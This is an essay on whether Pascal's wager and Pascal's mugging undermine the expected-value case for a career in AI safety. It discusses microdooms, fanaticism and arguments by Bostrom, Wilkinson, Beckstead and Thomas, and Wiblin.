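# Pascal's wager and the decision to work on AI safety

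## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the choice of a career

Pascal's wager is a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal asks his reader to multiply a possible reward by the chance of getting it, and to act on the result. Some people see the same reasoning in the case for joining AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. One more person has only a small chance of changing how AI turns out, but the stakes are so large that multiplying the two can make the case for joining look decisive. People disagree about whether this is a good reason to join or a misleading calculation. They dispute both the numbers and how a sensible person should act on small chances of very large outcomes.

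Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, received a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced at a press conference in Philadelphia that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. One machine learning professor, quoted by the Canadian technology site BetaKit, compared the move to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. By September his plan had changed, and he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the institute is hiring dozens of theorists and received its first ten million dollars from the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

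Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed to sit on MAISI's scientific advisory panel, although he is less worried than Tsimerman and does not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports that Tsimerman admits an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, but still wants everyone who can help to do so. Gowers supports him by calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

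A little over eight billion people are alive, and a thousandth of that is a little over eight million. This is an expected value in the technical sense, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a coin toss costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars on heads, you end up two dollars ahead half the time and one dollar behind half the time. The expected value is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1, or fifty cents, although no single toss can leave you fifty cents richer. Similarly, in the simplest case, Gowers's figure amounts to a 99.9% chance that the mathematicians make no difference to whether humanity survives and a 0.1% chance that they save everyone. Nobody is predicting that MAISI will save eight million people.

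Gowers's sentence starts with "if", so he is not claiming that mathematicians can achieve the 0.1%. He must also mean 0.1 of a percentage point, because a 0.1% cut in a 10% risk would lower it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the eight million would fall to about 800,000.

The bigger problem for someone choosing a career is that the 0.1% is the combined effect of mathematicians as a group. Suppose fifty people achieve it and share the credit equally. Then each has lowered the risk by one part in 50,000, which saves about 160,000 lives in expectation. If it takes a thousand people, each gets one part in a million and about 8,000 lives. These are averages, and the fifty-first mathematician may add much less than the first fifty did. The person deciding needs to know how much their own decision to join would change the probability of catastrophe, which from here on is called the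 *personal difference*.

A convenient unit for this is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Jurkovic, in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, converts one microdoom into roughly 8,000 present lives, by the same division as above. This conversion holds for extinction, but a catastrophe that left people alive, such as a permanent tyranny, would need a different one.

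### The wager

Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. He thought that reason could not settle the question, and argued that belief was the better bet regardless. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, lays the argument out as a table of utilities, numbers that represent how much a person values each outcome:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
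| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The infinity stands for salvation. The three other entries can be any finite numbers, so *f*₁ may include whatever a person gives up by living piously if God does not exist. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering for God is ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*), which is infinite. The expected value of wagering against is *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite. If the table is right, *p* is above zero, and a rational person takes the option with the highest expected value, then a rational person wagers for God.

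Pascal's wager leads to the same choice whether *p*, the probability that God exists, is one half or one in a trillion, because any positive number times infinity is infinity. Evidence about God's existence therefore can't change that choice unless it reduces *p* to zero.

Philosophers have found something wrong with nearly every part of this. The standard objections are:

- Infinite utility may make no sense, or a human being may be able to enjoy only a finite amount of it.
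- The table has one column for God, where it ought to have others for rival gods who reward different beliefs.
- A reader may have no probability at all for God's existence, or may set it at zero, as a strict atheist does.
- Maximising expected value may be a bad rule, since it would also have you pay any finite sum to play the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expectation that hardly anyone would pay much for.
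- Believing in God is not the only option with infinite expected value, because a person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads gets ½ × ∞, which is still ∞.
- Even if the bet is rational it may be wrong to take it, as the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford thought it was wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

The coin-toss objection also applies to ordinary actions. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer, so by the same arithmetic going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value. Every option then has the same expected value, and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

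Several of these objections depend on the infinite payoff in the top left corner, but multiplying probabilities by payoffs can also cause problems when the stakes are finite.

### The mugging

Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous but finite payoff seems to oblige you to give in to an absurd demand. The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The four arrows are part of a notation for very large numbers. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with that many threes in it.

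Bigger threats are less likely to be true, but on a standard formal way of assigning probabilities, their probability does not fall fast enough to offset their size. Solomonoff induction, the method Yudkowsky has in mind, gives each hypothesis a starting probability that depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and every extra bit halves that probability. A story about magic powers from outside the world needs a long program, so its probability is minute. But a very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can make his threat unimaginably larger while barely lowering its probability. Yudkowsky illustrates such a probability with a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

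The finite payoff makes the mugging harder to dismiss than the original wager, which Yudkowsky considered easy to answer. For every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who rewards only atheists, and since all the expected utilities are infinite, and so supposedly the same size, one can say that they cancel. Finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal. Perhaps paying the stranger could also, by some odd route, get 3↑↑↑↑3 people killed. But unless the chance of that exactly equals the chance that paying saves them, the difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every other consideration, and ordinary arithmetic favors paying.

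Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the stranger five dollars because it seemed rational, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He presented the puzzle as a problem of AI design, because a program that simply followed the calculation would pay the stranger, whereas a person would laugh the stranger off.

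The philosopher Nick Bostrom got the same result with far smaller numbers. His *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger proposes a deal instead: if Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will return tomorrow with ten times what is in it. Pascal declines and, when asked, puts the chance that the mugger would keep his word at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers two thousand times the contents. Pascal has a good reply to this. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

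The mugger then offers happiness instead of money. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal gives that one chance in a quadrillion. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in ten quadrillion. The mugger makes his offer only after hearing this figure. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, so ten quadrillion extra days of happy life would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Multiplied by one in ten quadrillion, that is 100 days, so Pascal stands to gain nearly 100 happy days in expectation. Pascal says that he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

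Pascal loses the argument because of four assumptions, most of which he accepted before he heard the offer. He said that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, with no upper limit. He gave a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance its full weight. He assigned a precise probability to a claim he knew almost nothing about, and he kept that probability the same however large the promise became, although he had already recognized that larger promises deserve lower probabilities. Anyone who thinks he should have kept his wallet has to reject at least one of these assumptions, and people disagree about which.

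### The career argument

A Pascal's mugging combines very high stakes with a very small probability, according to *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The entry criticizes how people sometimes apply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the probability.

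That still leaves open which probability has to be small. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that it is the probability that your own action averts the catastrophe. Defenders of AI safety sometimes answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if you do nothing, is high. Thornley argues that this reply fails because the baseline risk, often called p(doom), is not the relevant probability.

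Thornley's example is a coin that God will toss at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven, and tails sends everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that the probability of hell is 50%. He is right about the probability, but it gives you no reason to pay, because the chance that he can influence God's coin is still tiny. Thornley thinks that a person who works on AI has a far better chance of influencing the outcome than the stranger does, but he complains that somebody has to argue for this.

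In the discussion under the essay, one reader pointed out that the reply about p(doom) usually comes up when people debate what society or the US government should do. Thornley agreed that it works better there. He answered that the premise that a government can plausibly do something about a high risk is safe enough to leave unstated, but the same premise about one individual is far too doubtful.

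The argument that the individual hears is roughly the one behind 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, which tells readers that their career is their best opportunity to reduce AI risk. Spelled out as premises, it runs:

1. An existential catastrophe from AI would destroy something of value *V*.
2. If you join AI safety, you lower the probability of that catastrophe by *d*, your personal difference.
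3. Joining therefore does *V* × *d* of good in expectation.
4. Your next best career would do an amount of good *B*.
5. You should choose the career with the higher expected value.

It follows that you should join if *V* × *d* is greater than *B*.

Jurkovic assumes that it takes about $5,000 to save a life through the charities ranked highest by the evaluator GiveWell. If your next best career would let you give those charities $20,000 a year for forty years, your $800,000 would save about 160 lives, so *B* is 160. If *V* is the eight billion people alive today, the two careers save the same number of lives in expectation when *d* is 160 divided by eight billion, which is one in fifty million, or a fiftieth of a microdoom. Using deliberately simple models, Jurkovic estimates that one extra safety career reduces the risk by between 10 and 49 microdooms. Even if those estimates are a hundred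 times too high, the safety career saves more lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

Many supporters of the argument use a much larger *V*, because they also count the people who would otherwise have lived in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue in which Bostrom's mugger returns with arguments about the far future, gives a simple estimate. If the Earth stays habitable for about a billion years, with an average of a billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, there will be ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives. Bostrom had used the same figure to argue that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* reproduces his calculation, which multiplies one part in a hundred million by 10¹⁶ lives to get 10⁸.

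| Value at stake (*V*) | One microdoom is worth | Smallest *d* that beats 160 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion present lives | 8,000 lives | 1 in 50 million |
| 10 quadrillion future lives | 10 billion lives | about 1 in 60 trillion |

With the larger *V*, reducing the risk by one microdoom saves more lives in expectation than there are people now alive, and a career can be worth choosing at odds that people would ignore in daily life. This resembles Pascal's mugging, since the one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that Pascal gave the mugger, applied to ten quadrillion future people, comes to one life in expectation. There are therefore two arguments for the career. The first counts only people now alive and works if one person's contribution is about a microdoom, or even a good deal less. The second counts future people too and would work for almost any *d* above zero. A critic who calls this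 second argument Pascalian, meaning that its appeal rests on a huge payoff at a probability too small to take seriously in ordinary life, has a point.

Both versions depend on *d*, which nobody can observe. It has to account for replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not taken the job. Tsimerman told Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that MAISI would be thrilled if another group solved the problem of safe superintelligence before the institute opened. In that case, the institute would have contributed nothing to the solution. The value of *d* could also be negative, since a person who joins can make matters worse.

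*B* can also be disputed, and is easier to overlook. In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Guzey objects to the "immense opportunity cost" of devoting so many talented people and so much capital to existential risks when they could be solving real problems and building a better future. My example of the donor who gives $20,000 a year would poorly represent someone who might otherwise develop a vaccine.

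 A donor who gives $20,000 a year is a poor stand-in for someone who might otherwise have developed a vaccine.

There are roughly five responses to the argument. Some people accept the fifth premise without reservation and hold that expected value decides, however small *d* is. Others say that the odds are small but ordinary, and *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* supports them by noting that people routinely insure themselves and take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. Advocates of probability discounting would treat any probability below some threshold as zero, so a career whose *d* falls below it would get no credit for the catastrophe it might avert. Sceptics about the estimates think *d* is so speculative that nobody should choose a career based on a product that contains it. Finally, some people want to make a difference themselves, so they have a reason to prefer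 work that will very probably help someone over a bet that will very probably change nothing, even when the bet has the higher expected value.

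## The view that expected value decides, however small the probability

One response to the career argument is to accept it as it stands. On this view, your personal difference, *d*, can be as small as you like, as long as it is above zero and the value at stake, *V*, is large enough to make up for it.

### How large the stakes can get

The estimate of ten quadrillion future lives in the previous section is based on humanity staying on Earth. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom wrote that the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ biological humans at one time. Russell writes in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that, on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving a hundred thousand people directly. If a population of 10²³ lasted a hundred million years and each person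 lived for a century, there would be 10²⁹ lives, and one part in 10²⁴ of those is 100,000.

Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Russell finds this troubling because a person who acts on it gives up a hundred thousand lives with a 99.9999999999999999999999% chance of getting nothing in return.

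Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used a much larger estimate, on which a future civilization could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes the passage. Bostrom gives the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The sum goes like this:

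1. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation.
2. A billionth is 10⁻⁹ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
3. Multiplying 10⁵⁰ by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom himself puts the answer at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰, so his stated figure is ten billion times smaller than the one his inputs produce. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, since either number is far larger than the present population of the world. But it is uncomfortable that a sum used to guide people's choices can be out by a factor of ten billion without changing the advice. (Critics also dispute the size of the future itself, which is a matter for the section on whether the estimates can be trusted.)

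People who aren't utilitarians can reach a similar view. Russell cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill among the philosophers who have extended the conclusion to a broader range of ethical starting points. Their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* defends a demanding form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral consideration today. Roughly, they hold that in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are all close to the best for the far future. They discuss tiny probabilities as an objection to their own argument, since a case built on the far future may depend on them.

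Tarsney thinks the problem is practical for anyone who wants to do the most good with a career. They often have to choose between work that will probably do a fair amount of good, such as public health in poor countries, and work with a much smaller chance of doing far more, such as reducing existential risk. Multiplying the good each could do by its probability often seems to require choosing the second, even at odds of around one in 10³⁰. Tarsney's intuition is that taking the long shot is rational but not obligatory. Defenders of expected value have to explain why that intuition is wrong, and the best explanations come from philosophers who have examined the drawbacks of refusing such bets.

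### What fanaticism means

The usual name for the disputed view is fanaticism, and some philosophers have adopted the label for themselves. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it roughly as follows:

> For any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* large enough that getting *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

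For any given probability, however small, a fanatic holds that some payoff is large enough to make up for it. This doesn't bind him to accept every large promise. If a stranger's claim becomes less credible faster than the promised payoff grows, the expected value of paying the stranger shrinks as he raises his offer, and the fanatic can keep his wallet, unlike Pascal in Bostrom's story.

Fanaticism is also weaker than the rule that you should maximise expected value. It requires only that *some* payoff be large enough to justify the gamble. That payoff could be far larger than the one at which the expected values break even, so you could be very averse to risk and still be a fanatic.

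In Wilkinson's test case, you can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would spend it on bednets and is certain to prevent one death from malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Wilkinson sets the probability that your donation makes the difference at one in 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone who maximises expected value would fund the positronium research and let a person die of malaria, even though the donation would almost certainly achieve nothing.

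Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but he doesn't trust it. He cites experiments in which mock jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million. In another study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1% chance as zero are making a mistake, so Wilkinson gives little weight to their feelings about smaller chances. This is fair up to a point, but people can discover that they misjudge 1% risks by watching what happens to a few hundred patients, and they have no similar way to discover that a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ deserves its full weight.

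He also considers the philosopher Bradley Monton's argument that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because the results tend towards the average, but no one lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion gamble. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people making separate decisions, so some long shots will eventually succeed even if yours doesn't. That reply suits AI safety less well than it suits medical research, because people looking for different cures are making separate bets, while people trying to prevent the same catastrophe are largely betting on one event.

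### A chain of good trades

Wilkinson's first positive argument, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, doesn't rely on expected value. Suppose you can save one stranger for certain. Someone offers to multiply the number saved by ten in exchange for a 1% cut in your chance of success, giving you a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would accept. Someone then repeats the offer on the same terms, cutting your remaining chance by 1%.

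| Trades accepted | Lives saved if you succeed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | about 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.0043% |

After a thousand trades, you have about 43 chances in a million of saving anyone. If every trade was an improvement, and if improvements carry over from one trade to the next, the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain. The chain can continue past a thousand trades, so the chance of success can go as low as you like. The same reasoning works from any starting point, so it leads to fanaticism.

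Wilkinson's own version offers trades on better terms. The first raises the payoff from one life to ten billion lives and cuts the probability by one in a million, and later payoffs grow faster still. The argument needs only two premises. The first, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some small cut in probability. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

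Wilkinson admits that a determined opponent can deny the first premise. Below some probability, no payoff, however large, would then make up for a further reduction in the probability of getting it. He grants that people may find this less odd than fanaticism.

### Timid, reckless or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying, there is no afterlife, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers more swaps, each for a ticket worth ten times as many years as the one before and 0.1% less likely to work. You make 50,000 trades in an hour and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

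Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory lets an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain outweigh any sure thing, however good. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- A *timid* theory sometimes lets a slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the payoff, however large.
- An *intransitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

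A timid person refuses one of the devil's trades. Suppose they do so because the total value of happy years has a maximum, and ten billion years comes very close to it. They are then offered a fair coin toss that gives them ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If they accept one extra second of misery on tails, they will get 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead. The timid person turns down the extra years to avoid that second of misery, even though the chance of getting them is one half, because years added so close to the maximum are worth almost nothing.

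Another of their cases is a raffle. There is a one-in-ten chance that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 people. You can adjust the machine to save 10,000 instead, but it then has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That looks like an obvious improvement. A second adjustment raises the number saved to 100,000, or 998 if the machine fails. After a thousand adjustments, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it fails. The overall chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who thinks this drop outweighs any number of extra lives has to reject at least one adjustment that, if the ticket is drawn, very probably saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

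Wilkinson adds a dilemma. Suppose you would not give up saving 1,000 lives for certain to get a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If you would give up saving one life for certain to get such a chance, then multiplying every payoff by a thousand reverses your choice, although the two choices have the same structure and you claim to value each life equally. If you would refuse that too, and would refuse however small the sure benefit was, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher one. You would then have to know your odds with impossible precision before you could choose between an astronomical benefit and a negligible one.

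Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, for a reckless person, a version of the St Petersburg game can be better than every one of its possible results. Whatever you won, you would rather hand it back and play again, which makes it hard to say what the game is worth. Recklessness also leads to what they call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff beats any sure thing, then the same tiny chance of an infinite payoff must too. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build an extremely good utopia, but if they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably put nearly everything into searching for the infinite payoff until they were completely certain it could not be found.

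The remaining option is to give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this and refer readers to the large literature on the subject, but the devil's tickets illustrate the problem. A person who thinks each ticket better than the one before, and the first better than the final one, will prefer some other ticket to whichever one they hold.

Beckstead and Thomas call all three options deeply unpalatable and don't choose among them, but they give an argument that recklessness may be hard to avoid even if it is false. Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is correct and, as is standard, you rank options by a weighted sum of the utilities the theories assign. If one of those theories places no upper limit on utility, the weighted sum has no upper limit either. You will then behave recklessly even if you think the reckless theory is very probably wrong. They acknowledge that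 one could take this as an objection to the standard way of handling moral uncertainty.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post written in response to the paradox, rejects the demand for a theory that covers every case. It argues that formal decision theory is a tool people did without for most of history, and that they can stop using it without being irrational when the values become huge and the results absurd. I doubt that this helps much with choosing a career. It is easy to stop calculating when the devil reaches 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but someone deciding whether to join AI safety needs to know whether eight billion lives, or ten quadrillion, is already too many for the tool to work.

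### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Another argument for fanaticism, from Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, starts from the idea that what happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect what you ought to do today if your choice can't change it. As a simplified example, suppose option X has a 99% chance of saving nine lives, and option Y saves one life in the remaining 1% of cases. Suppose also that you are unsure whether one additional good life was lived in Egypt thousands of years ago, and that it was lived in exactly the cases where X would succeed.

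| | In 99% of cases | In 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| The Egyptian life | 1 | 0 |
| X and the Egyptian life | 10 | 0 |
| Y and the Egyptian life | 1 | 1 |

X is obviously better than Y, because it gives a much larger chance of saving many more people. If the Egyptian life makes no difference to the ranking, then the fourth row is better than the fifth. The fourth row is a 99% chance of saving ten lives and the fifth is saving one life for certain, so preferring the fourth means accepting the first trade in the chain. The same reasoning justifies every later trade, with more lives and smaller probabilities, and the chain leads to fanaticism. People who reject fanaticism must refuse a trade somewhere, and at that point their choice between X and Y will depend on what they believe about Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument with people in another galaxy.

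The principle that unaffected events never change the ranking is called Separability. Russell accepts that it is highly plausible and then proves that it is inconsistent with the very conclusion it was supposed to support. His proof uses lotteries in which the only thing that matters is the number of happy lives:

1. In lottery W, you toss a coin until it lands heads. There are two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on.
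2. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller: one, three, seven and so on. W is therefore better than either.
3. By Separability, playing W here and W again in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. (The two plays of W use the same tosses.)
4. Now link the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice the result of W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each of them still has the probabilities described in step 2.
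5. However the coins land, X and Y together give exactly twice the result of W, which is also what two copies of W give. So two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

Russell concludes from this contradiction that the argument from distant places fails, because either Separability is false or the number of lives is not all that matters. Wilkinson concedes that the simple version of the argument is unsound but maintains that its premises can be repaired. The contradiction requires a lottery with infinitely many possible results, while my Egyptian example has only two cases, so a principle restricted to simpler gambles could still support the argument. Russell agrees that restricted principles can support fanaticism if other assumptions are strengthened. He has to choose between plausible general principles and narrower versions of them, and says that he doesn't know whether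 fanaticism is true.

The 2022 paper contains a variant that Wilkinson considers even more damaging for his opponents. Suppose you are very unsure how much value the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley contained. With the right sort of uncertainty, even opponents of fanaticism have to prefer the long shot to the sure thing. Yet they know that if they spent years researching and settled how good life there was, they would prefer the sure thing whatever they found. Russell has a parallel objection to this argument. The general principle behind it, that you should not hold a preference you know you would drop if you learned more, is also inconsistent with fanaticism.

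The mathematics behind the Indus Valley case has a more practical use, which relies on a modest principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Considered alone, a long shot never dominates a sure thing, because the sure thing gives a better chance of doing at least a little good. Tarsney found that the long shot can dominate when you judge your options by the total value in the world and are very unsure what that total is.

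The donor from the previous section can save 160 lives for certain. An alternative is a career with a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion. Suppose your best estimate of the world's total value has an even chance of being wrong by more than 160 million lives' worth, and your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve that gives unusually high probability to extreme values. Saving the 160 lives raises the chance that the world reaches your best estimate by about 3 in ten million. The career raises it by about 5 in ten million, and it also gives a larger increase in the chance of reaching every other level of total value. On these assumptions, the career is better by stochastic dominance, without any appeal to expected value.

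The required uncertainty grows as the odds get longer. At odds of one in 10³⁰, it would have to be measured in units of about 10³² lives instead of 160 million. Tarsney therefore thinks that stochastic dominance can justify many ordinary gambles while leaving people free to refuse the most extreme ones. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's argument covers many long shots with odds of at least one in a billion, and probably much longer odds too. A personal difference of one microdoom would be well within that range. These conclusions depend on the shape of the uncertainty and on caring about the total value of the world rather than what you add to it.

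### What fanaticism would mean for a career

If you personally raise the chance of saving Bostrom's 10⁵⁰ expected lives by more than about one in 6 × 10⁴⁷, joining AI safety saves more lives in expectation than the donor's 160. Almost anyone who is more likely to help than harm could claim that much, including a person with no relevant skills or one who expects to spend one afternoon on the subject.

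But the same reasoning supports other projects just as well. If your career would avert one microdoom, it is worth 10⁴⁴ lives on Bostrom's figures. Suppose the positronium researchers have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of creating 10¹⁵⁰ lives. Their project is worth 10⁵⁰ lives, a million times as much as your career, and a fanatic who believed those numbers would have to leave AI safety and join them. Another group could then claim an even higher expected value. Fanaticism implies that *some* payoff is large enough to justify a long shot, but not that AI safety is the long shot to choose.

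A fanatic can reasonably object that the researchers' numbers are invented and that the real probability is much lower. But that objection requires evidence about what each project can achieve, which the size of *V* was supposed to make unnecessary. Infinite payoffs make the position worse, because an infinity-obsessed fanatic has to ask which career would most raise the probability of an infinite payoff. Nobody has much idea how to answer that, and Beckstead and Thomas worry that it could leave people unable to judge most of their options.

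Beckstead and Thomas take the most promising reply from Bostrom. Perhaps the best way to pursue an infinite payoff is to make sure that humanity survives and flourishes, since a flourishing civilization would be better placed than we are to find such a payoff if there is one. In that case someone working to prevent an existential catastrophe is doing the right thing on either count, and can leave the positronium research for later. I think this is the strongest argument a fanatic has for preferring AI safety to stranger projects. It applies equally to preventing pandemics or nuclear war, though, so the choice among these causes still depends on ordinary estimates of the risk and of what one person can do about it.

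This view also gives people reasons that few of them would recognize as their own. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the main reason to avoid smoking might become the hope of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value, with lung cancer a minor consideration. Similarly, the main reason to prevent an AI catastrophe would be a remote chance of infinite value later on, and the deaths of eight billion people would matter very little by comparison.

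### The case that counts only people now alive

Most people who worry about AI worry about those deaths, and an argument that starts from them doesn't have to assume fanaticism or count future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do, even if they count only the present generation. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to other public spending.

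By the same approach and the earlier figures, one person's career in AI safety saves more present lives in expectation than the donor does if *d* is above one in 50 million. You can accept this comparison without accepting a bet at one in 10²⁰, let alone one in 10¹⁰⁰. You could hold that value has an upper limit, or that people may ignore chances below one in a billion, and still think a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is worth more than 160 lives.

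Even if fanaticism were true, it wouldn't establish this argument. Going from 160 certain lives to a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion is like making about 1,375 trades, each of which cuts your chance of success by 1%. Each trade adds only about 1.3% to the number of lives, whereas each trade in the chain described earlier multiplied it by ten. Plenty of people would accept a 1% cut for a tenfold increase but hesitate over an increase that barely makes up for the cut. So the argument from present lives needs something close to the expected value rule to hold at odds of around one in a million, as well as a believable estimate of *d*.

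## The view that the odds are small but ordinary

Many people in AI safety think that one person's chance of making a difference is small in the way that the chance of an engine failure is small, and that people act on such chances all the time. They don't want to defend bets at odds of one in 10²⁰.

### A calculation from 2015

Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put numbers on this claim in 2015. Critics kept calling AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and he complained that they were ignoring what people in the field believed. Someone in the field, he wrote, might reason like this:

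1. There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within a hundred years.
2. There is a 30% chance that people can solve the problem of making it safe if they work on it harder and earlier.
3. A team of five suitable people who start now and continue through their working lives would supply 1% of that, which raises the chance of a solution by 0.3 percentage points.
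4. The solution matters only if superintelligence arrives, so the team has a 10% × 0.3%, or 0.03%, chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 percentage points.

That is 60 microdooms, or about one chance in 17,000. With eight billion people alive, the safety career would save 480,000 lives in expectation, compared with 160 for the donor in the earlier example. If Wiblin's figure were a thousand times too high, the safety career would still save more lives than the donor, at 480 in expectation.

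Wiblin was happy for people to argue that his numbers were far too optimistic or that it would be better to wait. He objected to critics who said "Pascal's mugging" without making either argument.

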